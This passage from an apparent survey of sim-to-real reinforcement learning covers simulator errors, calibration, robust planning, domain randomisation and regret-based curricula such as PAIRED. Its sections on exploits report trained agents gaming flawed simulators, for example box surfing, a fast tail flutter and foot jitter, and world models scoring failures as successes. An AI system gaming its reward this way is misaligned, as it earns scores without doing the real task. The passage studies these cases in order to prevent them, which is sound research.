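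When training chooses between policies, the loss in real performance can be twice the simulator's scoring error. The simulator might score the policy that is best in reality 4.72 too low and another 4.72 too high, and training would then prefer the second even if it were actually up to 9.44 worse. This is a worst case, and errors at different steps often partly cancel out. Optimisation makes cancellation less likely because it favours policies whose errors all raise their scores.

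The guarantee also requires ε_T to cover every state and action, but engineers usually measure a simulator's accuracy on data collected by an earlier policy. The survey gives a second version of the lemma that adds a term for the difference between that policy and the new one. This term can grow as training changes the policy, and good accuracy on the old data becomes less reliable evidence that the simulator is accurate in the states the new policy visits.

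### Exploits in physics simulators

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, includes agents that repeatedly exploited bugs in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Seekers earned reward for keeping hiders in view. They learned to climb onto a box, grab it and "surf" to the hiders' shelter, because the physics engine let an agent propel itself even when it wasn't standing on the floor. A real robot on a box couldn't do this, because the box would push back on it with equal force.

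A more recent case involves a soft robotic fish, which swims by flexing its tail with a single motor. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) rewarded a policy for bringing the fish closer to a target. Their simulator calculates the force of the water from the fish's current speed and ignores the wake. Simulated thrust grows with the square of the tail's speed, which is proportional to the size of the stroke times its frequency, so a stroke half as large at twice the frequency produces the same thrust. When the policy could command the motor directly, it learned a small, fast flutter.

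Real fish get much of their thrust from the vortices that large strokes create, so there is little reason to expect the flutter to work in water. Maloney and colleagues fitted their water model to tail movements of 1 to 4 hertz, but only 44 per cent of the power in the flutter's tail velocity lay below 4 hertz. They never ran the unconstrained policy on the real fish, so its failure there is a prediction.

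The researchers first tried the obvious repairs, but limiting the motor's speed led the policy to make smaller strokes at a higher frequency, and smoothing its commands also raised the frequency. The successful repair let the policy set only the shape, size and frequency of a regular stroke, and capped the frequency. In simulation, 97 per cent of the power then lay below 4 hertz. With this policy, the real fish came within 5 centimetres of 11 of 22 targets in undisturbed water. It missed all four targets that lay to the side and slightly behind it, because the restriction kept it from turning tightly enough.

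Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, found a similar exploit in a four-legged robot. The simulated robot earned high reward by rapidly jittering its feet, which the physical robot couldn't do.

Training can also select among reward functions, not just policies, which gives it a second way to find a simulator's errors. In a system called Eureka, a language model writes 16 candidate reward functions at a time, a simulator trains a policy with each, and the results guide the next batch. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that one reward found this way, without randomised physics or an instruction to the language model about safety, produced a policy with a forward speed of 0.0 metres per second on a real four-legged robot. The simulator error responsible can't be identified from that figure alone.

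### Exploits in learned world models

Some newer simulators replace hand-written physics with a world model, a neural network trained on recordings to predict what will happen after an action, often as a short video. Its errors are harder to list in advance than errors in hand-written physics, such as a wrong mass or a missing force. *WoVR* (2026) warns that if a world model predicts false successes, reinforcement learning rewards exploiting the model's systematic errors instead of making progress on the task.

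In *A Case of Mistaken Identity*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three world models by having each predict the results of five different actions from the same starting situation, then comparing the predictions with the results in a conventional simulator. In a model called Prophet, the robot's arm moved as commanded, but the object often ended up where a different action would have put it. Around points of contact, Prophet's predictions were worse than assuming the choice of action made no difference. The rank correlation between its scores for candidate actions and their simulated outcomes was 0.06, so choosing the highest-scoring action was barely better than choosing at random. A policy trained on such predictions could earn reward for a movement that would leave a real object untouched.

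Other errors consistently make actions look more successful than they are. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot demonstrations, for example by making the gripper let go too early, and ran the altered actions to see which actually failed. On one set of tasks, a published world model gave success-like scores to about 80 per cent of 484 such failures. Most robot recordings show only one action in each situation, so a model can fit them well without learning how a different action would change the outcome.

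### Calibrating the simulator on real data

The direct remedy is to correct the simulator's errors through system identification, which means adjusting its parameters until its predictions match measurements of the real system. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear comparison of results before and after such a correction, although the search was for robot designs and fixed motor programs, not learned policies. AI coding agents designed small robots from standard parts to cross obstacles such as walls, gaps and ropes. People then built every design that passed in simulation.

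The first simulator used published data about the parts. Fifteen designs passed in it, but none crossed the real course in 44 attempts. Tyres slipped, gears came apart and joints gave way. One kind of friction pin resisted turning with 4.5 newton-millimetres of torque, but the simulator had assumed 24.5. An AI agent then requested bench measurements, compared simulated runs with videos of the real ones, and added missing effects to the simulator, such as joints separating under load. Of the new designs that passed in the corrected simulator, 66 per cent crossed the real course.

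The two figures come from different sets of designs, so comparing them doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of calibration. The corrected simulator predicted the real outcomes for 20 of the original 22 designs, but its makers had fitted it to videos of those same designs. Even after calibration, a third of the new designs that passed in simulation failed in reality, including more than half of those at the hardest level. For the two easier levels, Nehme and colleagues sent videos of each failure back to the agent that had designed the robot, and one round of redesign raised the share of working robots from 73 to 93 per cent. The project required 135 physical robots and an estimated 240 hours of building, repair and testing.

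Calibration can also match the measurements with physically wrong values. Maloney and colleagues' water model has no vortices, so the fitting procedure compensated by giving the tail fin implausibly large drag and lift. With some combinations of body mass and water coefficients, the simulated fish swam backwards while making a forward stroke. Taking the masses from the design files instead of fitting them removed the fault. Such a fit may predict well within the range of the measurements but badly outside it, and an optimiser is not confined to that range. For cases where the equations themselves are wrong, Aljalbout and colleagues describe training a neural network, also on real data, to add the missing effects, such as extra air forces on a fast drone.

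For learned world models, calibration means further training on better data. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* repairs a world model by training a small add-on to predict how the results of two actions from the same starting point differ, which raised the rank correlation from 0.06 to 0.36. Although the repaired model was still far from accurate, training policies in it raised success on a real robot from 46.0 to 76.5 per cent across four scenes.

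Xu, Hu and colleagues retrained their world model on the altered actions, including those that had failed. In each of four training runs, the share of failures it scored as successes fell from about 80 per cent to between 30 and 43 per cent. But in the run they examined most closely, it scored 38 per cent of real successes as failures, up from 31 per cent. On another set of tasks, the retrained model was still no better than chance at telling success from failure.

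*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) points out that a world model calibrated once and then left fixed can become inaccurate as the policy changes during training. It therefore alternates between improving the policy and retraining the world model on the improved policy's attempts. After two rounds, real-world success had risen by 36.7 per cent on one task and 26.6 per cent on another.

*Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) notes that when outcomes involve chance, a simulator that predicts more accurately does not necessarily produce a better policy. It proposes adjusting the simulator to maximise the real-world performance of the policy trained in it. This is close to Dennis's definition of a good specification, which requires only that the specification lead to a good policy. However, adjusting the simulator this way requires repeatedly running policies in the real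 world to measure their performance.

### Planning for the worst model

Measurements always leave some uncertainty, and a robust Markov decision process builds it into the problem. The designer supplies a set F of possible transition models instead of one, and the algorithm looks for the policy whose return is highest under the worst of them:

max over π of [ min over P in F of J(π, P) ]

The reward can be uncertain in the same way. The policy is scored on how it does in the least favourable model, so an exploit that works in only some of the models does not raise that score.

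Suppose the warehouse arm can reach into a bin quickly or carefully. The quick approach always succeeds with a heavy bin and never with a light one, while the careful approach succeeds 80 per cent of the time with either. If 1 per cent of training levels have a light bin, ordinary training selects the quick approach, which succeeds 99 per cent of the time overall. A robust method selects the careful approach because its worst success rate is 80 per cent rather than 0. If every bin in the warehouse is heavy, the careful approach's success rate is 20 percentage points lower than the quick one's.

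*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reviews ways to reduce the drawbacks of this approach. The problem is NP-hard for an arbitrary set of models, so no efficient general method is known. It becomes manageable if the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. But this allows combinations that could never occur, such as a floor that is slippery whenever the robot brakes and sticky whenever it tries to slide, which makes the policy even more cautious.

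A less cautious version limits how likely each model can be. If the designer knows that at most 10 per cent of the bins are light, the quick approach averages at least 0.9 and remains better. If up to 30 per cent could be light, the quick approach's average could fall to 0.7, and the careful approach is better. Muratore and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in simulation with a method that trains on the levels where the policy does worst. The method improved performance in difficult conditions, such as low friction, but reduced it somewhat in normal ones.

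The designer still has to choose the set of models. If the set is too wide, it may include a model in which every policy fails, and comparing worst cases then gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. If the designer didn't think of a light bin, the set won't include one, and the robust policy may handle a light bin as clumsily as any other policy would.

### Adding noise

The easiest remedy is to disturb the simulation on purpose. Muratore and colleagues trace this to early robotics work that used very simple simulators and added random noise to the sensors and motors during training. The noise was meant to stop a policy from relying on small details of the simulation. For example, a trick that requires a gripper to touch one exact point earns little reward if the gripper's position varies by a few millimetres each time.

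Too little noise leaves the exploit intact, while too much can hide information the real sensors would supply and teach the arm to move more slowly than necessary. Maloney and colleagues measured the noise of the real fish's sensors and rounded it up, so that training was never less noisy than the pool.

The wrong kind of noise may not help at all, as with the random depth noise in *DiffuDepGrasp*. Domain randomisation also varies the simulator's physical parameters, but it can't remove an exploit that every variant rewards. In the fish simulator, changing the water coefficients by 20 per cent would alter the amount of thrust, but thrust would still depend on tail speed in the same way, so a small, fast flutter would still earn as much reward as a large, slow stroke.

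## Why randomised environments are often too easy

Domain randomisation can fail even when the simulated physics is right and the real situation lies inside the parameter space. Random draws mostly produce disorderly levels that soon become easy, so an agent can train on millions of them without learning to handle an ordinary structure such as a wall with a doorway.

### The procedure and its objective

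Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trace domain randomisation to a 1997 paper on evolutionary robotics by Nick Jakobi. To use it, engineers usually start by building a simulator close to the real system and calibrating it, as *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes. They then choose which parameters to vary and set a range for each. Before every episode, the simulator draws a value for each parameter, typically independently and uniformly. The agent plays the episode, and the learning algorithm updates the policy. The distribution of parameter values stays the same throughout training. The engineers then run the policy in the real world, often with no further training.

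Training looks for the policy that solves

max over π of E[J(π, θ)], with θ drawn from D

Here θ is a level, D is the fixed distribution and J(π, θ) is the policy's expected return on that level. Dennis and colleagues equate a uniform D with Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which holds that someone with no reason to favour any possibility should treat them all as equally likely.

### Why it can work

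*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017), from OpenAI and UC Berkeley, was an early success. The researchers trained a neural network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. The training images were crude renderings that looked nothing like photographs. Each had random colours and patterns on every surface, random lights, a slightly shifted camera and up to ten irrelevant objects. The researchers hypothesised that, with enough variety in training, a real image would look like one more variation.

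On 480 real webcam images, the network located objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. The team passed the network's estimates to standard motion-planning software, and a real robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts in increasingly cluttered scenes. As far as the team knew, no one had previously controlled a real robot with a deep network trained only on simulated colour images.

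Some kinds of variation mattered much more than others. Accuracy fell sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 textures. When training left out irrelevant objects, the average error in scenes that contained them rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Adding random noise to the images made almost no difference.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a formal account of why this works. An image o(x, e) depends on relevant properties x, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones e, such as its texture. Training minimises the average error over independent draws of both:

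L = E[ℓ(o(x, e), y)]

where y is the correct answer and ℓ measures the error. If y does not depend on e, a network that relies on texture will go wrong whenever the texture changes. Training therefore favours predictions that ignore it.

Physical parameters are harder, because the right action often does depend on them. A robot arm should grip a slippery carton more tightly than a dry one, for example. Engineers therefore often give the policy a memory so that it can adjust to the level it is in, such as by tightening the arm's grip when a carton starts to slip.

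Tobin and colleagues also had an advantage because their network only reported positions and never chose an action. Every scene with random textures gives practice at ignoring texture. Other skills can be practised only in particular arrangements of the world, which random draws may hardly ever produce.

### Walls are rare in random mazes

Dennis and colleagues studied an agent that has to find a goal in a grid of 13 by 13 cells while seeing only a small patch in front of it. Their level generator could place up to 50 blocks, enough to fill about 30 per cent of the cells. Suppose each cell holds a block with probability 0.3, independently of the others. For one particular row to form a wall with exactly one gap, 12 cells must hold blocks and one must be free. The gap can be in any of 13 places, so the probability is

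13 × 0.7 × 0.3¹² ≈ 0.0000048

or about once in 200,000 levels. An agent that trained on a million levels would meet such a wall in that row about five times. Counting all 13 rows and 13 columns, one turns up about once in 8,000 levels.

Under these draws, every arrangement with a given number of blocks is equally likely. Far more of those arrangements are scattered than orderly, so almost every level is an open space dotted with obstacles. The agent can usually head for the goal and sidestep whatever is in the way. People, by contrast, build long walls with few gaps. Similarly, a warehouse simulator that drops a dozen cartons at random positions will almost never produce the neat stacks that a worker makes.

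The best-known example of the resulting failure is Four Rooms, a layout in which a cross-shaped wall with a few gaps divides the grid. In *PAIRED*, Jaques and Dennis (2021) show an agent trained on randomised grids that could not find the goal there, and explain that it had never learned to walk round walls. The layout is easy for a person, and Dennis and colleagues note that a nearly straight path usually leads to the goal. Random sampling could also have produced this layout, since its number of blocks was within the training range, so the failure came from poor coverage of the possible layouts rather than from an inaccurate simulation.

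However, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) later reported in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the randomised agents in the original experiments had trained with 25 blocks, not 50. When they allowed 50, randomisation did better than the curriculum method that Dennis and colleagues had proposed, and it solved almost all the test mazes after about 500 million training steps. Even with 25 blocks, their randomised agents earned an average return of 0.9, out of a maximum of 1, on one layout with sixteen rooms.

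Complete walls are very rare at both densities, so the agents that succeeded must have learned mostly from something else. Wall fragments are a plausible source, because doubling the density makes them much more common.

| Structure in a 13-by-13 grid | Each cell blocked with probability 0.15 | Each cell blocked with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Three blocks in a straight line | about 1 per level | about 8 per level |
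| Five blocks in a straight line | about 1 in 56 levels | about 1 in 2 levels |
| A wall with one gap in a given row | 1 in 700 million levels | 1 in 200,000 levels |
| A central cross with one gap in each arm | 1 in 300 trillion levels | 1 in 300 million levels |

(The first two rows give the average number of places in the grid where such a line occurs. The last allows any clutter inside the rooms.)

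An agent that often has to get round a line of five blocks may learn to follow a wall of thirteen, even if random levels rarely contain one. So the rarity of a layout is weak evidence that an agent trained on random levels will fail on it. It matters more whether the agent can learn the required skill from pieces that random levels contain. This may be harder when a task needs several steps in the right order, such as fetching a key before trying a door, because practising one step may earn no reward.

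Jiang and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in CarRacing, a game in which the agent steers a car from images of the track. Their simulator generated each training track as a smooth closed circuit shaped by up to 12 random control points. The tracks were of average complexity and had few sharp turns. They then tested the agents on copies of 20 Formula One circuits, which are too intricate to describe with 12 control points.

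The randomised agents drove moderately well. Random tracks occasionally included a hairpin, and the game gives reward throughout the lap, so an agent gets useful feedback even if it later runs off the road, whereas in the maze it earns nothing unless it reaches the goal. Agents that practised mainly on the harder random tracks still drove significantly better, which suggests that the generator could produce useful tracks but did so too rarely.

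### Levels the agent has already solved

Random levels also lose their value as the agent improves. Suppose a level pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent succeeds with probability p. Many learning algorithms compare the return from each episode with the return they expect, and change the policy in proportion to the difference. A success is then 1 − p better than expected, and a failure is p worse. The average size of the difference is

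p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

This equals 0.5 when the agent succeeds half the time and about 0.02 when it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. When the agent always succeeds or always fails, the difference is zero and the episode provides no learning signal.

The level's learnability is half of this quantity, or p(1 − p), and is at most 0.25. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) justify this measure by treating p as the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p as the room left for improvement. They measured learnability for randomly sampled levels and found that, averaged over training, the mean was 0.01 and the median was 0.00.

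A million such levels have the same total learnability as about 40,000 levels that the agent solves half the time. Any level that the agent solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time has a learnability of at least 0.16, so given the mean, fewer than one level in ten can have been of this middling difficulty.

The typical random level was too easy, with a median success rate of 0.99, but a large minority were too hard. The mean success rate was only 0.69, and since so few levels gave mixed results, most of the failures must have come from levels that the agent almost never solved. Some of these may have been impossible.

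These figures need two qualifications. The agents had trained on levels chosen for their learnability, and agents trained only on random levels might have found more of those levels instructive. Learnability also ignores improvements other than a higher success rate. In the maze experiments by Dennis and colleagues, agents earned more reward for reaching the goal sooner, so an agent that always succeeded could still learn to take shorter routes. But it would be learning to cross open ground faster, which does little to help it navigate around walls.

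A fixed distribution of levels doesn't adjust as the agent improves. Early in training, an agent can learn from many random levels because it fails at nearly everything. Once it can handle scattered blocks, most new levels resemble ones it can already solve, but the simulator keeps generating them at the same rate.

### What an average leaves out

Even with unlimited training, the objective may favour a policy that fails on rare levels. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five levels, in which a score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 on every level. Five others each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which is different for each policy. If the levels are equally likely, the first policy averages 75 and the others average 80. Domain randomisation therefore picks a policy that fails on one level in five, even though the first policy succeeds on all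 of them.

Changing the probabilities of the five levels doesn't help, because at least one level always has a probability of 20 per cent or less. The policy that fails only on that level averages at least 80, so the reliable policy never has the highest average. To select the reliable policy, the designer needs a different objective or a distribution that changes with the policy being tested.

Averaging is sound when the scores measure what the designer values and the levels occur as often in deployment as in training. Under those conditions, an average of 80 is better than one of 75. But a uniform distribution usually stands in for frequencies that nobody has measured, so a level that makes up a thousandth of the simulator's output may be the one the robot meets every day.

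Training can put very little pressure on a policy to learn a rarely needed skill. In the maze experiments, the reward for reaching the goal was 1 − 0.9 × M/T, where M is the number of steps taken and T is the maximum allowed. If T is 250, each extra step lowers the reward by 0.0036. If complete walls appear in one level in 8,000, learning to get round them adds at most 0.000125 to the average return. A change to the policy that achieved this but added one unnecessary step in every 28 levels would lower the average. A neural network can, in principle, learn to behave differently only when there is a wall, which would avoid extra steps on other levels. But training puts little pressure on it to do so, and small side effects on common levels can easily outweigh the benefit.

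Average scores can also hide the problem. Rutherford and colleagues tested agents on 10,000 random, solvable levels of a simulated robot-navigation task. Agents trained by domain randomisation and by several curricula had similar average success rates, but they differed more clearly on the small percentage of levels where each agent did worst.

### Random levels that no agent can solve

Randomisation can also make environments too hard. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) trained agents that received a new grid and a new instruction in each episode, such as to go to a ball and then to a red square. The grids had one to six rooms, the tasks had up to five steps, and the agent earned a reward only for finishing the whole task.

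When the simulator drew grids and tasks independently, only 2.7 per cent of the pairs were solvable. Many tasks mentioned objects that the grid did not contain, and every additional step made this more likely. For example, if each step had an independent 40 per cent chance of being possible, a five-step task would be possible in about 1 per cent of grids. Agents trained on these random pairs solved almost none of the test problems.

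The researchers then restricted each task to objects present in its grid, which raised the share of solvable levels to 83.4 per cent. Agents trained with randomisation then solved about 91.6 per cent of a set of hand-designed test problems, matching those trained with curricula. The curricula had already worked with the original sampler, and gained only 1 to 3 per cent from the better one. Because only the sampling rule changed, this comparison is strong evidence that the scarcity of solvable levels caused randomisation's earlier failure. It also shows that a designer can sometimes fix randomisation with a better sampling rule instead of a curriculum.

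Such a rule can be hard to write. Some of the remaining pairs were impossible because the task required unlocking a door whose key the agent could not reach. Ruling out every such case might require the generator to solve each problem before setting it.

A maze wall requires neighbouring cells to match, and an instruction task is solvable only if the instruction matches the grid. Drawing the parts independently removes these connections, so the mazes are too open and most instructions are impossible to carry out.

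If every policy scores zero on impossible levels, adding them lowers every policy's average score in the same proportion and doesn't change which policy is best. It does waste training, because when 2.7 per cent of pairs are solvable, 973 of every 1,000 episodes can never yield a reward, and a policy early in training will fail most of the other 27.

Penalties change this, because training on impossible levels can then make the agent stop trying. The robot-navigation simulator used by Rutherford and colleagues gives 4 points for reaching the goal and takes away 4 for a collision, along with some smaller terms. Suppose an agent can't tell which levels are possible, and each attempt succeeds on a possible level and ends in a collision on an impossible one. Moving is then worthwhile only if more than half the levels are possible. Otherwise the best policy is to stay put, even if every real building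 has a route to the goal. This conclusion follows from the reward rather than from an experiment, and an agent that can recognise a dead end would avoid the problem.

Ranges that are too wide can make a policy overcautious even when every level is solvable. In the earlier example of a careful reach and a quick one that fails with light bins, training with domain randomisation produces a policy that uses the careful reach once light bins make up more than 20 per cent of the training levels. If an engineer widens the range of masses so that 30 per cent of simulated bins are light, but all the real ones are heavy, the arm uses the careful reach even though the quick one would always have worked. A policy with memory could reduce this loss by nudging the bin to judge its weight before choosing a reach.

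### When plain randomisation is enough

Domain randomisation works best when few parameters affect what the agent should do. A difficult situation becomes rarer with each additional parameter that must take an unusual value to produce it, as with the light bin full of glossy, tightly wedged packages. Parameters that the agent should ignore don't have this effect. Tobin and colleagues varied the textures, lights and camera together, but no combination of them required a special response.

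It also helps if difficulty varies smoothly. An arm that can hold a carton at one friction value will usually come close to holding it at a slightly lower one, so training at each level prepares the arm for similar levels. A maze's difficulty can change abruptly, because one more block can close the only route to the goal. Rutherford and colleagues found that agents trained by randomisation and by curricula performed very similarly on mazes with 30 blocks instead of the usual 60. In the robot-navigation task, however, agents trained on highly learnable levels kept a clear lead even after the researchers halved the maximum density of obstacles. The agent in that task has to control its speed and turning as well as find a route, so a level with few obstacles can still be difficult.

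The ranges must also include the real situation without being much wider than necessary. In the earlier example of a bin lighter than 100 grams, only about 1 per cent of levels had a realistic bin. If measurements allowed the engineers to lower the upper limit on the bin's mass from 5 kilograms to 500 grams, the share would rise to 11 per cent. Calibration therefore makes realistic levels both possible and more common, although a range that is too narrow may exclude a bin the robot later meets.

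Engineers can test for some of these problems before building a curriculum. They can run the current policy ten times on each of a thousand random levels and count the levels with mixed results. If there are very few, more random training will probably add little. But a high score on random levels doesn't show that the agent can handle walls, because those levels contain so few of them. The engineers also need to test it on some layouts copied from the place where it will work.

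## Curricula that search for the agent's weaknesses

A designer who can't list the difficult layouts in advance can have a program look for them. Dennis and colleagues call this task unsupervised environment design. The designer supplies a simulator with free parameters, and an algorithm chooses their values, usually based on what the current policy can and can't do. The designer still decides which parameters can vary, but no longer has to say how often each value should occur. Domain randomisation is the simplest case, because it ignores the policy.

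### An adversary that minimises the return

The obvious method is to train a second neural network, an adversary, that sets the environment's parameters and receives the negative of the agent's return as its reward. If the agent has never learned to walk around walls, the adversary gets more reward by building them, and the agent gets practice that random levels rarely provide.

But a wall with no gap lowers the return even further. In the maze simulator, an agent that never reaches the goal scores 0, the lowest possible return. If the agent moves only along rows and columns, four blocks can seal off a goal, or two if the goal is in a corner, and the adversary can place 50. Jaques and Dennis show a maze in which such an adversary left the agent no route to the goal. Every policy scores 0 there, so the agent learns nothing. The adversary has no reason to build anything else, because its own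 reward can't go higher.

Minimising the return works better when something else limits the difficulty. Dennis gives the example of chess, where any simple model of an opponent will play imperfectly, so a policy trained against it need not learn to play well. A policy that does as well as possible against the strongest opponent should also do well against the others. The rules of chess restrict what an opponent can do, whereas the maze adversary can make the task impossible.

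### Regret

A sealed maze differs from a usefully difficult one in that no other policy could do better on it. Regret measures how much better the best policy for a level would do there than the current policy:

Regret(π, θ) = J(π*_θ, θ) − J(π, θ)

Here J(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ, and π*_θ is the best policy for that particular level. On a sealed maze both terms are 0. On a maze the agent has mastered they are equal. Regret is large only where the agent does badly and another policy would do well. A minimax regret policy makes its largest regret as small as possible:

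min over π of [ max over θ of Regret(π, θ) ]

The warehouse arm can use a quick reach, which fails only with light bins, or a careful one, which works 80 per cent of the time with either kind. The quick reach has a regret of 0 with heavy bins and 0.8 with light ones. The careful reach has a regret of 0.2 with heavy bins and 0 with light ones, so its largest regret is lower. Choosing at random, with the quick reach used one time in five, does slightly better: the regret is 0.16 with both kinds of bin, and no other mixture has a lower maximum. Adding a bin with its lid welded shut would not change any policy's largest regret, because every policy has zero regret on it, but it would reduce every policy's worst return to 0.

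Minimax regret also limits specification error. Suppose the simulated return measures what the designer values, and every real situation matches some level in the parameter space. The best single policy for the real mix of levels, π*, can't beat the best policy for each level taken separately. So, whatever the real mix is,

E[J(π*, θ)] − E[J(π, θ)] ≤ E[Regret(π, θ)] ≤ largest regret of π

The left-hand side is the specification error. An arm whose largest regret is 0.16 therefore falls at most 16 percentage points short of the best possible policy, whether light bins are common or rare, so the designer never has to count them. However, that arm succeeds only 84 per cent of the time in a warehouse where every bin is heavy and the quick reach would never fail. The bound also does not cover fidelity faults, such as a bin that is too heavy in every level.

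### Three rules for deciding under ignorance

In decision theory, people decide under ignorance when they know the possible outcomes but have no probabilities for them. John Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared several criteria for such decisions by which axioms they satisfy. Dennis and colleagues draw on this literature to match three ways of training an agent to three decision rules. The third training method is PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), which they propose.

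| Training method | Levels it generates | Decision rule | What the rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Uniform draws, whatever the policy | Insufficient reason (Laplace) | The highest average return |
| Minimax adversary | Those where the policy's return is lowest | Maximin (Wald) | The highest worst-case return |
| PAIRED | Roughly, those where the policy's regret is highest | Minimax regret (Savage) | The lowest worst-case regret |

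Two small problems from the same paper show how the first two rules can go wrong. In both, a return of 75 or more counts as success and a return of 0 or less counts as failure. The first problem has two levels, and no policy can succeed on the second level. One policy scores 0 on both levels, and the other scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second. The second problem is the earlier five-level example.

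| Problem and policy | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels: scores 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Two levels: scores 100 and −1 | 49.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Five levels: scores 75 on all | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| Five levels: scores 100 on four, 0 on one | 80 | 0 | 100 |

In the first problem, maximin selects a policy that forgoes a success worth 100 points to avoid losing one point on a level where success is impossible. In the second, averaging selects a policy that fails on one level in five. Each rule selects the more successful policy in the other problem, but only minimax regret does so in both.

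Minimax regret has its own drawback, which is that the policy chosen in training can depend on what other policies turn out to be achievable. Suppose policy X scores 0.9 on one level and 0.3 on another, while policy Y scores 0.5 and 0.6. X's largest regret is 0.3 and Y's is 0.4, so X ranks higher. Now someone discovers policy Z, which scores 0 and 1. The best score on the second level rises to 1, so X's largest regret becomes 0.7, while Y's stays at 0.4. Y now ranks above X, although neither policy has changed and Z isn't selected.

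The match between curricula and decision rules extends beyond these three. Dennis and colleagues prove that, in a finite problem, almost any sensible ranking of deterministic policies is equivalent to ranking them by average return over some distribution of levels, provided the distribution can depend on the policy. The ranking can't place one policy above another if the second policy's worst result is better than the first's best, and it must treat two policies as equal if both are certain to give the same result. Dennis's thesis describes such distributions as claims that the designer makes about the policy. A maximin objective, for example, amounts to the claim that "the world is one of the worst for your policy". Such a claim can be much easier to specify than a detailed description of the world, but it may be false.

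### How PAIRED works

Nobody has the best policy for every level, so PAIRED estimates regret by comparing two agents. It trains three neural networks together: a level generator, a protagonist, and an antagonist. The protagonist is the agent the designer intends to use, and the antagonist is used only to show what is achievable. Each round of training has four steps.

1. The generator builds a level. In the maze experiments it sees the whole grid and places one object at a time, starting with the agent and the goal and then adding up to 50 blocks. It also receives a fresh set of random numbers each time, which lets it vary the mazes.
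2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes on that level. They see only a patch of 5 by 5 cells and the direction they are facing.
3. The program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The generator and the antagonist both receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives minus the regret. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then updates all three.

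If the antagonist's returns are 0.9, 0.7 and 0, and the protagonist's are 0.6, 0 and 0, the estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average, or 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Dennis and colleagues found that using the antagonist's best episode made the estimate less noisy and gave the generator better credit for mazes that were hard but solvable.

This choice also means that the estimate can be positive when the two agents are equally good. Suppose each solves a level with probability p, success pays 1, failure pays 0, and each plays two episodes. The antagonist's best return averages 1 − (1 − p)² and the protagonist's mean return averages p. The difference is

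1 − (1 − p)² − p = p(1 − p)

which is exactly the level's learnability. So even without a stronger antagonist, the generator earns most from levels of middling difficulty.

The protagonist cannot influence the antagonist's score, and subtracting that score adds noise to the protagonist's reward. Dennis and colleagues therefore also tried giving both agents the ordinary maze reward and using regret only for the generator. Agents trained this way learned to solve longer mazes, but the settings that worked best in tests on new mazes used regret for all three networks.

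The generator's design mattered even more. The agents learned to solve mazes with a shortest route of about 15 steps when the generator placed one object at a time, but only about 2 steps when it chose the contents of all 169 cells in order. The researchers suspect that the untrained cell-by-cell generator built mostly impossible mazes. Both agents score 0 on those, so the regret is 0 and the generator gets no signal about how to improve.

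### Why the levels start easy

The maze reward, 1 − 0.9 × M/T, falls as the number of steps M rises. With the step limit T at 250, a perfect run earns about 0.9 on a maze with a 28-step route and 0.6 on one with a 111-step route. Suppose the antagonist already plays perfectly and the protagonist can't yet solve any maze.

| Maze | Antagonist's return | Regret when the protagonist solves nothing | Regret once it has mastered the short maze |
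|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Long | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first the short maze has the most regret, so the generator builds short mazes. Once the protagonist solves them as fast as the antagonist, they yield no regret, and the generator gets more reward from longer ones. By contrast, a minimax adversary initially gets the same reward from all three mazes, because the protagonist scores 0 on each. Later it gets as much reward from the impossible maze as from the long one.

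The argument depends on the reward for speed. In *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine tasks that give a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, however long the agent takes, with a generator that can't build impossible levels. The best possible return is then the same everywhere, so regret is highest where the learner is least likely to succeed. An untrained agent's chance of finishing a task by luck shrinks exponentially with the number of consecutive steps. If each step has a one-in-two chance, the agent completes a three-step task one time in 8 and a ten-step task one time in 1,024. Maximising true regret would therefore mean making every task as long as possible from the start.

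Replacing the perfect policy with a real antagonist doesn't solve this. If both agents fail at every long task, the estimated regret is 0, so the generator gets no signal that shorter tasks would help. Gur and colleagues conclude that in either case the curriculum may be no better than random levels.

### When a minimax regret policy is sure to succeed

Dennis and colleagues prove that a policy that minimizes its maximum regret succeeds on every level where success is possible, under three conditions. Every return must count as either a success or a failure. The spread of returns within each class must be smaller than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. And there must be one policy that succeeds on every level where any policy can.

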